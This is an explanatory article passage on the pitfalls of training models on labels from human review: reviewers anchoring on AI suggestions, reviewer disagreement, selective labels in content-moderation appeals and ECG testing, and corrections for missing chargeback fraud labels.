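Appeal reviewers are also susceptible to anchoring, because they usually know that the platform removed the post. They may also have a long queue. *AppealMod* (2023), which describes a system for reducing moderators' workload, lists bias and decision fatigue among the difficulties of reviewing appeals at scale.

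To test the effect of time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. Under the limit, the experts didn't abandon correct answers for wrong ones more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight. A reviewer under time pressure may therefore produce labels closer to the model's answers.

In some studies, reviewer error depends heavily on skill. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was misleading. Advanced residents scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

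Nine readers of brain scans showed a similar pattern in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3%, while very experienced readers' ratings didn't change. But the very experienced readers in Dratsch's study did lose accuracy, so seniority alone doesn't make a reviewer's labels safe. A developer can record who reviewed each case and estimate a and b separately for junior and senior staff.

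Disagreeing with a model often takes more work than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, justify forgoing a biopsy and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the output avoids all this but may lead to unnecessary treatment. Appeals can have a similar imbalance. At Meta, for example, a second reviewer is needed only if the first disagrees with a removal.

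Beck and colleagues tested a small version of this burden. Half of their participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections, so they let more errors through (raising b) but also rejected fewer right answers (lowering a). Accuracy alone would not have shown these opposing changes. It was 68% for this group and 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether an answer is right and another supply the replacement.

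A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more of its mistakes than people who liked it, and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers.

### How much reviewers disagree

Where there is no biopsy or later outcome to check against, a developer can at least measure how often reviewers agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers usually report kappa:

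κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, yet the average κ across languages was only 0.25. Scams were so rare that annotators could agree on nearly every tweet by answering "no". For hate speech, κ was 0.50.

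The task in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) is closer to an appeal, because Arabic-speaking annotators judged posts that Facebook had removed. They agreed more when they applied Facebook's written rules (κ = 0.52) than when they gave their personal opinion (κ = 0.37), but they still disagreed often. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts agreed with each other more (κ = 0.58) than crowd workers did (κ = 0.36).

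The running example is fairly optimistic by comparison. Two of its reviewers, judging the same contested removals independently, would agree 82% of the time, for a κ of about 0.64. For κ to fall to 0.52, each would have to be wrong about 14% of the time instead of 10%. This conversion assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but reviewers who share a misunderstanding can agree and still be wrong.

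Disagreement is also concentrated in difficult cases. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky using the same guidelines. They disagreed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated and on none of the safe posts. Most disagreements involved rude, intolerant or threatening content. If contested cases resemble the moderated posts more than the safe ones, an error rate measured on ordinary posts will underestimate reviewer error on appeals.

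### When reviewers still improve on the model

Reviewers can make many mistakes and still be more accurate than the model. The model was wrong about 550 of the 990 contested removals, while the reviewers were wrong about 99. Using the reviewers' decisions as labels, instead of the model's, cuts label errors in this group by 82%.

Upholding a decision leaves the model's label as it was, so only reversals can improve or damage the training set. Review helps when correct reversals outnumber mistaken ones:

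p(1 − b) > (1 − p)a

With a and b at 10%, review reduces the number of wrong labels only if p is above 10%. Contested removals, at 56%, are well above that, and random ones are at 20%. But suppose only 5% of a later model's removals are wrong. In 1,000 random removals, the same reviewers would make 45 correct reversals and 95 mistaken ones, doubling the number of wrong labels from 50 to 100. Reviewers who improved the old model's labels would make the new model's labels worse, unless the developer gave them more time or added a second opinion.

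Professionals aren't always more accurate than the model to begin with. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, and models have improved a lot since then.

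In that trial, though, everyone worked from the same written facts. There is most reason to trust a reversal when the reviewer has relevant information the model lacked, and much less when the reviewer looks at the same input for a few seconds with the model's answer on the screen.

### Blind review and several readers

In a blind second review, the reviewer judges the case without seeing the model's answer or the first decision. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. Pesapane's results suggest that the software should also lock the reviewer's initial answer and store any later change separately. Otherwise the reviewer can overwrite that answer after seeing the model's.

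*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) uses a safeguard that takes less work. Its reviewers see the AI's suggested label but have to select one from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This probably prevents some careless approvals, but it may not reduce anchoring much. When Schroeder and colleagues showed annotators the suggestions as plain text, the annotators also had to select the labels themselves, and they still followed most of the suggestions.

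Blinding requires paying for another reading, and the reviewer loses the model's help. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists were correct on 86.2% of the unaltered cases when they worked alone and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. A blind label may therefore be less accurate on average, but it is better evidence of where the model is wrong.

Blind review can also be hard to arrange. A moderator working through an appeals queue knows that the platform removed every post in it. The platform could mix in posts it had left up and hide the original decision on all of them. In a hospital, a second clinician could read the record later without seeing the model's recommendation, but would miss whatever the first one learned at the bedside.

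Several independent readers can reduce random error. If each is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. The third reader is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens in 18% of cases. Meta's appeal rule has no third reader, so a post stays down when the first two disagree.

The table shows these options applied to the 990 contested removals. The hours are based on five minutes per reading, the average in *PAM* (2025), where three raters checked AI-generated answers against written policies.

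| Procedure | a | b | "Reversed" labels that are right | "Upheld" labels that are right | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 990 | 83 |
| Reverse only if two reviewers agree | 1% | 19% | 99.0% | 80.7% | 1,529 | 127 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 2.8% | 2.8% | 97.7% | 96.5% | 2,158 | 180 |
| Three reviewers for every case | 2.8% | 2.8% | 97.7% | 96.5% | 2,970 | 248 |

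The two-reviewer rule produces very reliable reversals, but it also upholds nearly twice as many wrong removals. It suits a developer who trains only on reversals, but one who also uses upheld decisions as labels would do better with a third reviewer to settle disagreements.

These figures assume that the readers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half of each reader's errors come from a misunderstanding they all share, so that everyone is wrong about the same 5% of cases. A majority of three would then be wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more readers could not bring the rate below 5%. Showing all the readers the same suggestion can have a similar effect. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they hadn't seen the suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen.

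Sometimes reviewers disagree because nobody can know the answer. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or another event had made it impossible to see whether the patient would have recovered. Three to five experts independently estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Shen and colleagues turned the estimates into probabilities and used those for training instead of yes-or-no labels. Similarly, if two of five moderators think a post breaks the rules, its training label can be 0.4 instead of 0.

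## Which cases are contested and which are not

Better reviewing improves labels only for cases that reach a reviewer. In the running example, users do not contest 9,010 of the 10,000 removals, so reviewers never see the 1,450 of those that are wrong.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases receive them. Bail is a common example, because a court learns whether a defendant would misbehave before trial only if the judge grants bail (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*). A model trained on released defendants therefore learns about people whom judges already considered fairly safe, sometimes for reasons not recorded in the file.

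*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) set out the problem for machine learning. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026), the 2017 paper showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions limit what anyone can learn about different decisions.

Medical statisticians had met the same problem much earlier, and Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983 as verification bias. Researchers measure how well a cheap test works by comparing its results with those of a definitive test, such as a biopsy. But doctors order few biopsies for patients whose cheap test was negative, so most of the disease it missed goes undetected.

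Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors order a biopsy for everyone who tests positive and for one in ten of the others.

| | All 1,000 patients | The 253 with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, test negative | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, test positive | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, test negative | 810 | 81 |
| **Share of ill patients the test finds** | 80% | 97.6% |
| **Share of healthy patients the test clears** | 90% | 47.4% |

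Looking only at patients who had a biopsy makes the test seem much better at finding disease than it is, and much worse at clearing healthy people. If doctors picked the one in ten without any further clue about who was ill, a researcher can recover the left-hand column by counting each of those patients ten times. This correction gives a wrong answer if doctors picked the patients who looked unwell.

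### When contested cases can stand in for the rest

For the reversal rate to estimate the model's error rate, users would have to contest wrong and right removals equally often, and reviewers would have to make no mistakes. With weighting, a developer can manage with less. Liu and colleagues state two conditions, which in the notation of the running example are:

P(C = 1 | X, Y) = P(C = 1 | X), and P(C = 1 | X) > 0 for every X

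The missing-at-random assumption is that, among posts that look the same to the model, users contest wrong removals no more often than right ones. The overlap assumption is that every kind of post has some chance of being contested. Liu and colleagues use a strict version, in which that chance always stays above a fixed minimum greater than zero.

Appeals are likely to break both conditions. People who know that they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, so C depends on Y directly, and the features don't fully capture what the author knows. The decision to appeal also depends on the stakes, since a business that has lost its account has more reason to complain than someone whose joke was removed. Some users don't appeal because they don't notice the removal, don't know that they can appeal, or expect the platform to refuse. Overlap fails for posts from abandoned accounts, whose owners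 won't appeal. Overrides based on something missing from the chart have the same weakness.

The effect on the contested cases follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that a contested removal is wrong = odds that any removal is wrong × (contest rate for wrong removals / contest rate for right removals)

In the running example, 20% of removals are wrong, so the odds that a removal is wrong are 0.25. Users in both groups are five times as likely to contest a wrong removal as a right one, so the odds that a contested removal is wrong are 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, a probability of 55.6%. Only the ratio between the contest rates for wrong and right removals matters here, so a group that rarely appeals can have the same reversal rate as one that appeals ten times as often.

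### Equal reversal rates, unequal coverage

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Contested | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| Reversed | 490 | 49 | 539 |
| **Reversed, as a share of contested removals** | 54.4% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| **Reversed, as a share of all removals** | 9.8% | 0.98% | 5.4% |
| **Removals that are truly wrong** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong removals labelled as violations | 550 | 955 | 1,505 |

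The true error rate lies between the two reversal figures and is not close to either. Under the platform's simple labelling rule, 1,505 wrong removals become training examples of violations, because nobody contested 1,450 of them and reviewers upheld the other 55.

Group B's users appeal a tenth as often as group A's, so by these labels the model is wrong in 9.8% of group A's removals and 0.98% of group B's. A developer who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that the model works ten times better for group B. The next version would be trained on 450 corrected mistakes about group A's posts and 45 about group B's.

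Groups can also have equal reversal rates when the model makes more mistakes in one than in the other. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among labelled cases do not guarantee equal results in the whole population. Suppose 2,000 of group B's removals were wrong instead of 1,000, and users contested 3.75% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Group B's reversal rate would still be 54.4%, although the model would be making twice as many mistakes for group B as for group A.

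### How many platform decisions users appeal

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to handle complaints themselves and to publish the totals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

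The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the complaints for which very large platforms disclosed an outcome. The platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%. The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 11.8% at Snapchat, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing any outcomes.

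Calculating a contest rate requires the number of decisions as well as the number of complaints. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the number of actions that eight platforms took on their own initiative in the same six months. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions and 15.4 million complaints, or about 6 complaints per 100 actions. Snapchat's rate was 0.7 per 100.

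These rates are rough. Complaints also cover decisions that began with someone else's report, and Trujillo and colleagues found large gaps between the platforms' own reports and the EU's central database of moderation decisions, which should list the same actions. Using the database's count raises TikTok's contest rate to 9% and Snapchat's to 19%.

TikTok's figures also show how far a reversal rate can be from an error rate. The company reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, meaning that 2.4% of the content it flagged was acceptable, but it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints. Those reversals equal about 2.8% of TikTok's own-initiative actions, which is more than 2.4% even without counting mistakes that nobody appealed. This doesn't prove that either number is wrong, because the precision figure covers only automated moderation and the complaints cover more.

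Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) includes a table of removals and complaints in the EU by type of violation. The table covers ordinary posts, not advertisements, from January to June 2025.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded | Posts restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |
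| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0 |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 35.6 | 22% | 7.9 |
| **All, including other reasons** | 23,800,120 | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3 |

Users contest hateful conduct removals eight times as often as cybersecurity removals but win far less often, so Meta restores about 2.5% of the removed posts in each category. These rates are approximate because some complaints concern removals from an earlier period. A developer who labelled uncontested removals as correct would get the same error rate for both categories. But almost every cybersecurity complaint succeeded, so many more of those removals may have been wrong without users complaining. This seems less likely for hateful conduct, because users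 contested a fifth of those removals and mostly lost.

### Who appeals

There is little direct evidence about who appeals. Max Davy writes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the tendency to appeal varies considerably between individuals and groups, but gives no figures by group. Davy compares uncontested mistakes to crimes that victims never report to the police. Criminologists estimate unreported crime by surveying the public, but a platform can estimate its uncontested mistakes by checking a sample of its own decisions.

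The contest rate can change over time. In one of Davy's examples, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, so the contest rate fell by about half, while successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably begun to remove more acceptable posts, but the appeals can't show how many.

Demotions give the clearest sign that contest rates depend on circumstances. In a demotion, the platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. The table combines the Facebook report with Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) for the same six months.

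| Posts demoted for nudity or sexual activity | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Demotions | 496,991 | 1,849,505 |
| Complaints | 86,405 | 489 |
| Contest rate | 17.4% | 0.03% |
| Complaints that succeeded | 56% | 53% |
| Demotions lifted after a complaint | 9.8% | 0.01% |

This is a real and more extreme version of groups A and B. The success rates are nearly equal, although Facebook's users complained roughly 650 times as often. Meta doesn't explain the gap. Instagram's users may not have known about the demotions or found how to contest them. If Meta treated uncontested demotions as correct, its labels would make Instagram's system look almost free of mistakes.

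Higher stakes probably increase appeals too, though the evidence is mixed. Instagram users contested 27% of account terminations, while sellers on Facebook Marketplace contested 1.4% of listing removals. But Facebook users contested only 3.5% of account terminations, possibly because Facebook closes more fake accounts, whose operators can open new ones instead of appealing.

The question about the two groups in the running example also applies to languages. On Instagram, the share of automated removals that Meta later overturned ranges from 6.1% for posts in Spanish to 22.1% for posts in Danish. The Danish classifier may be worse, or Danish speakers may appeal more. Meta doesn't publish contest rates by language, so outsiders can't tell which. Meta also cautions that not every restored post was removed in error, and not every post removed in error is restored.

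Platforms can also limit who can appeal. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. The law lets a platform temporarily stop processing complaints from these users, so even a justified appeal from one of them may produce no label.

### Three ways to treat uncontested cases

A developer who retrains on appeals must decide how to treat the removals that nobody contested. The table shows what each choice implies in the running example.

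| Treatment | Labels used | Wrong labels | Implied error rate, group A | Implied error rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label them correct | 10,000 | 1,549 | 9.8% | 0.98% |
| Drop them | 990 | 99 | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Keep them without a label | 990 | 99 | Between 10% and 92% | Between 1% and 99% |
| **True error rate** | | | 20% | 20% |

**Labelling uncontested removals correct** is the simplest choice, and it still produces fewer wrong labels than having no appeals. Without review, all 2,000 wrong removals would be labelled correct. With review, 1,549 labels are wrong, of which 1,505 are wrong removals that were not reversed and 44 are right removals that reviewers reversed. But most of the improvement goes to group A, whose wrong labels fall from 1,000 to 590, while group B's fall from 1,000 to 959.

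**Dropping them** leaves a much smaller, cleaner dataset in which nine out of ten posts come from group A. The gap between the groups' implied error rates disappears, but both rates are far too high. A model trained only on these labels would estimate that a typical removed post has a 46% chance of breaking the rules, when the true figure is 80%. With a threshold of 50%, it would stop removing such posts, including the 8,000 that do break the rules.

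If a developer knew that users contest wrong removals five times as often as right ones, they could divide the odds of error among contested removals by five to get the odds among all removals. But the developer can't calculate that ratio from appeals alone, because it depends on how many wrong removals went uncontested.

**Keeping them without a label** avoids treating silence as agreement. The model can still use the posts to learn how people write, and the developer can calculate how much the missing labels might matter. After allowing for reviewer error, group B has 50 known mistakes among 5,000 removals, and the 4,910 uncontested removals could each be right or wrong, so the error rate is between 1% and 99%. That range is too wide to be of much use, but 90 appeals can't narrow it without further assumptions.

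To narrow the range, developers often let a second model fill in the missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues work out what this does to a comparison between groups. For a simple difference in rates between two groups, the result is:

observed gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂)

Here r is the share of a group's cases without a real label, and e is the predictor's average overestimate of the rate in those cases. If the predictor learns from contested removals, it will estimate that 54.4% of the uncontested ones are wrong too. The overestimates cancel out when the two groups are compared, so the estimated gap is correctly zero, but both estimated error rates are 34 points too high.

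Labelling every uncontested removal as correct is the same method with a predictor that always predicts "violation". Together with the small net effect of reviewer error, that predictor makes group A's rate 10 points too low and group B's 19 points too low, creating a gap where none exists. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to close the observed gap may do so by exploiting the predictor's mistakes, without making the decisions fairer.

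Keeping the cases unlabelled does the least damage of the three options, provided that the developer then learns something about them, for example by auditing a random sample.

### ECGs and heart attacks

In the running example, dropping uncontested cases shifts every estimate in the same direction but doesn't change which posts look worst. In November 2026, Schubert and colleagues reported a medical example in which the ranking was reversed.

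They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. It includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but blood tests show no damage. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms clearly and others hardly at all. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by examining the arteries through a catheter, but only in patients they already suspect have the syndrome.

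The data came from the emergency department of an urban teaching hospital. Doctors performed catheterisation within ten days of 2,437 visits, and in 796 of these (32.7%) the patient received a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers used this treatment as the label and trained three existing ECG models to predict it. They applied the models to 65,854 visits after which patients had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. These visits had no treatment label, so the researchers checked whether the patient had a major cardiac event within 30 days, which happened after 12.7% of the visits.

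In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on an archive from Chongqing, China, with 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients. All the patients had undergone catheter examinations, and doctors had recorded the form of disease. They tested these models on the same emergency patients. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a model with a lower AUC tends to rank patients in the wrong order.

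| Model | AUC for treatment, tested patients | AUC for a major event, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the hospital's tested patients** | | |
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 |
| **Trained in Chongqing to predict** | | |
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a typical ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
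| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |

The hospital's own models did well on patients like those in the training data and worse than chance on everyone else. The unstable angina model was the most misleading. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the lowest-scoring tenth had a major event, compared with 5.7% of the highest-scoring tenth.

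Schubert and colleagues trace the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. Suppose one patient in ten has a form of the disease that never shows on an ECG. Among 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, pain or blood results lead doctors to test 60 of the 100 who have this form, and doctors test only 45 of the other 900. Among 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs, doctors test most patients, including 90 of the 100 with this form and 720 of the other 900. Of the patients tested, 57% of those with normal ECGs have this form, compared with 11% of those with abnormal ECGs. A model trained on these patients learns to associate a normal ECG with a higher risk of disease.

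This is the same Bayes calculation as for appeals. In the appeals example, the ratio of contest rates was five in both groups of users, so the ranking did not change. Here the ratio of testing rates is 12 for normal ECGs and about 1.1 for abnormal ones, so the ranking flips. The ranking could also flip with appeals. If users contest the removal of a post full of slurs only when they were quoting someone else, most contested posts of that kind will be acceptable, and a model trained only on those may learn that slurs are harmless.

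In a simulation, weighting the tested patients by their true chance of being tested prevented the reversal, but weighting them by the model's own inputs did not. The labels were not missing at random, because the chance of being tested depended on clinical information the model never received.

The hospital results are less clear-cut than the simulation. The comparison for the hospital's own models changes both the patients and the outcome, and a major cardiac event isn't the same as a missed diagnosis. The unstable angina result may also have a simpler explanation. In the Chongqing data, patients with heart attacks would mostly count as negative examples of unstable angina, so the model could learn to give low scores to ECGs that look dangerous. The NSTEMI model worked nearly as well as the STEMI model, although the researchers thought NSTEMI might be harder to detect from an ECG. Still,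 the heart attack models show that an ECG contains useful information about untested patients, which the hospital's own models failed to learn from their labels.

### Mistaken approvals

When a model wrongly leaves a post up, the post's author has no reason to complain. The error is appealed only if somebody else sees the post, reports it, has the report refused and contests the refusal. At Tumblr, Automattic received 153 appeals from people who had reported something. It classed 144 as invalid because they didn't concern a past decision, and approved one.

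Facebook users who report posts are more persistent. They made 1.94 million complaints about ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed 190,252 posts as a result. But these complaints can cover only posts that someone reported. Company figures listed by Trujillo and colleagues put the recall of Facebook's automated moderation at 52% for the second half of 2025, which suggests that it missed about half of the violating content. Card payments have the opposite gap, because a cardholder can dispute an approved payment but a declined one leaves no outcome to check.

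If the platform labels uncontested approvals as correct too, each violation that nobody reported becomes an example of an acceptable post. Most corrections also favor leaving posts up. Meta restored about four posts after an author's complaint for every one it removed after a reporter's complaint. A model trained on those corrections will tend to become more lenient, even if it already leaves up too many posts that break the rules.

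## Card payment disputes as fraud labels

Payment companies have long trained fraud models on disputes. A dispute looks like a better label than a successful appeal, because the person complaining usually knows whether they made the purchase. But a blocked payment can't lead to a dispute, some victims never complain, and some people dispute purchases they made themselves.

### How a chargeback works

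Suppose a cardholder doesn't recognise an $80 charge from an online shop and reports it to the issuer, the bank that gave them the card. If the issuer accepts the claim, it records a reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and takes the money back from the shop's bank. This reversal is called a chargeback, and the shop's bank usually collects the money from the shop.

The shop can accept the loss or contest it by sending evidence through its bank, such as proof that a courier delivered the goods to the cardholder's home. The industry calls this stage representment. If the shop wins, it gets the money back.

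A developer can therefore take the label from the cardholder's first claim, from the reason on the chargeback or from the result of the contest, and these may differ. First claims arrive sooner but are more often false.

Online businesses also get labels from their own investigators (Tax, de Vries et al., *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, 2021).

### Three gates

*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) describes three gates that a fraudulent payment must pass to be labelled as fraud. The issuer must authorise the payment, somebody must report the fraud, and the report must arrive before the developer trains the model (maturity). Dhama, who works at Mastercard, illustrates the gates with invented figures for a network that handles a million payments a month, 10,000 of them fraudulent.

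| Stage | Frauds left | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 10,000 | |
| Authorised | 6,000 | The system declines 4,000 |
| Reported | 4,000 | Cardholders don't notice small charges, or issuers absorb the loss |
| Matured | 2,500 | Some disputes are slow, especially across borders |
| Correctly labelled | about 2,300 | Some reports carry the wrong code |

A developer who labels all other approved payments as genuine will find 2,300 frauds in about 960,000 payments, a rate of 0.24% instead of 1%.

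Very few of the "genuine" labels are wrong. The 3,500 unreported or late frauds make up about 0.4% of approved payments, whereas 16% of the uncontested removals in the running example were mistakes. But those 3,500 are 58% of the frauds that were approved. Because fraud is rare, a model's overall accuracy can look high even when most of the fraud labels are missing.

Dhama's assumption about delay is close to what one company has measured. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *TRIDENT-Seq* how long fraud labels took to reach the payments company Ant International. For payments made in April and May 2026, 65.5% of the labels received by late October came within 30 days, 85.7% within 60 and 93.9% within 90. A developer training on month-old payments would therefore miss about 35% of the labels, compared with 37.5% (1,500 of 4,000) in Dhama's example. The true share is slightly higher,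 because the count leaves out labels that had not arrived by late October.

The gates also change which frauds the model learns from. If issuers process clear cases faster, recent training data will contain too much obvious fraud. Dhama adds that a criminal who knows which kinds of payments have the slowest disputes can concentrate on those, without knowing anything about the model.

### Customers who dispute their own payments

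Some cardholders dispute a payment because they forgot the purchase or don't know that a relative used the card. Others keep the goods and lie to get their money back, which is first-party fraud. Dhama suggests that 5% to 15% of labeled genuine payments are labeled "fraud", but cites no data for this range.

Even a much lower rate would matter, because genuine payments are common. Dhama's network approves about 954,000 of them a month. If one in 1,000 led to a false dispute, issuers would receive about 950 false reports alongside the 4,000 true ones, so nearly one report in five would be false. The falsely disputed payments are ordinary purchases, and a model trained on them labeled as fraud may learn to block good customers.

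Representment, in which a merchant contests a chargeback, gives some of these labels a second review. Dhama proposes using the outcomes to estimate how many fraud labels are false. But merchants probably contest only the disputes that are worth the effort, and an honest merchant with no proof of delivery can still lose. An uncontested chargeback is weak evidence of fraud, much as a default decision is weak evidence of a moderation mistake.

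### A correction for missing labels

Dhama's proposed method combines a prediction with a weight. The prediction stands in for labels that never arrived. The weight makes each label that did arrive count for similar payments without one, a technique called inverse-probability weighting. In its simplest form:

corrected label = f(X) + [O / (g₁ × g₂ × g₃)] × (label − f(X))

Here f(X) is the predicted probability of fraud, and O is 1 if a label has arrived and 0 if not. g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the estimated probabilities of passing the authorisation, reporting and maturity gates. If a payment has no label, its corrected label is the prediction. If a payment has a prediction of 0.3, a fraud label and a 25% chance of passing all three gates, its corrected label is 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1. Corrected labels can exceed 1 because they are not probabilities for individual payments. The developer trains the new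 model on the corrected labels of many payments, and the high and low values average out.

Combining the two parts helps because the estimate can still be correct if one of them is wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar payments are fraudulent, and labels have arrived for a random half of the payments, including 100 of the frauds.

| Prediction f(X) | Estimated chance of a label | Resulting fraud rate |
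|---|---|---|
| 10% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 20% (right) |
| 20% (right) | 25% (wrong) | 20% (right) |
| 10% (wrong) | 25% (wrong) | 30% (wrong) |

The full method, the sequential triply robust estimator, applies this idea to each gate separately. It uses a series of predictions, each based on the information available at that stage, such as the result of an identity check after authorisation or an investigator's notes after a report. At each gate, the method needs either the estimated chance of passing or the predictions for that stage to be right.

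This flexibility is useful because some gates are easier to model than others. A payment network can observe every approval decision and how long past labels took to arrive, but issuers' reporting habits vary widely. In the simple formula, a bad estimate of g₂ makes the whole weight wrong, so the result depends entirely on f(X). In the full version, the developer can rely on the estimated pass probabilities at the first and third gates and on the predictions at the second.

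Small issuers need extra care because estimates of how much of their fraud they report are unstable. In Dhama's example, a regional bank with 500 payments a month appears to report only 15% of its fraud, so each label would count 6.7 times. The developer can move this estimate towards the network's average of 60%. Raising it to 45% would make each label count 2.2 times.

A developer who knows how common false labels are can also adjust for them. Dhama treats false disputes as noise with known rates. Because dishonest customers choose when to dispute, Dhama leaves a fuller model of first-party fraud for later work.

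### Does the correction suit chargebacks?

Dhama proves that the estimate approaches the true fraud rate as data accumulates, if the paper's assumptions hold. The paper includes worked examples with invented numbers, but no simulation or test on real payments.

One of these is the missing-at-random assumption. Dhama considers moderate departures from it, such as issuers that report expensive frauds more often, and derives limits on the resulting bias. But chargebacks are an extreme departure, because cardholders mostly report payments they believe are fraudulent.

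Dhama advises estimating g₂ from whether approved payments eventually receive a fraud report. In the example network, 4,000 out of 960,000 do on average, or 0.4%. With g₁ at 96% and g₃ at 62.5%, each fraud label would count 400 times, so the 2,500 labels would represent a million frauds, as many as there are payments in the network.

To get the right total of 10,000, the developer needs the chances for frauds alone: 60% for authorisation, 67% for reporting and 62.5% for maturity. Each label then counts four times. But dispute records don't show what share of fraud goes unreported, since an unreported fraud looks like a genuine payment. A good prediction doesn't solve this either, because if nearly all the labels that arrive are "fraud", the correction can only push the estimate up.

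The developer could label old, undisputed payments as genuine, but this would again mislabel unreported frauds. Estimating how many there are requires outside evidence, such as an investigation of randomly chosen undisputed payments. This can't help with payments that an issuer always declines, so any label for those is an extrapolation from other payments.

Dhama writes that direct validation is impossible because the true labels are missing, and suggests indirect checks. One is to see whether the estimated fraud rate stays the same when the developer waits longer for labels. Beyond these checks, developers could take a dataset with known labels, hide some of them as the gates would, and see whether the method recovers the right fraud rate. They could also test the maturity gate on real data, since the late labels eventually arrive.

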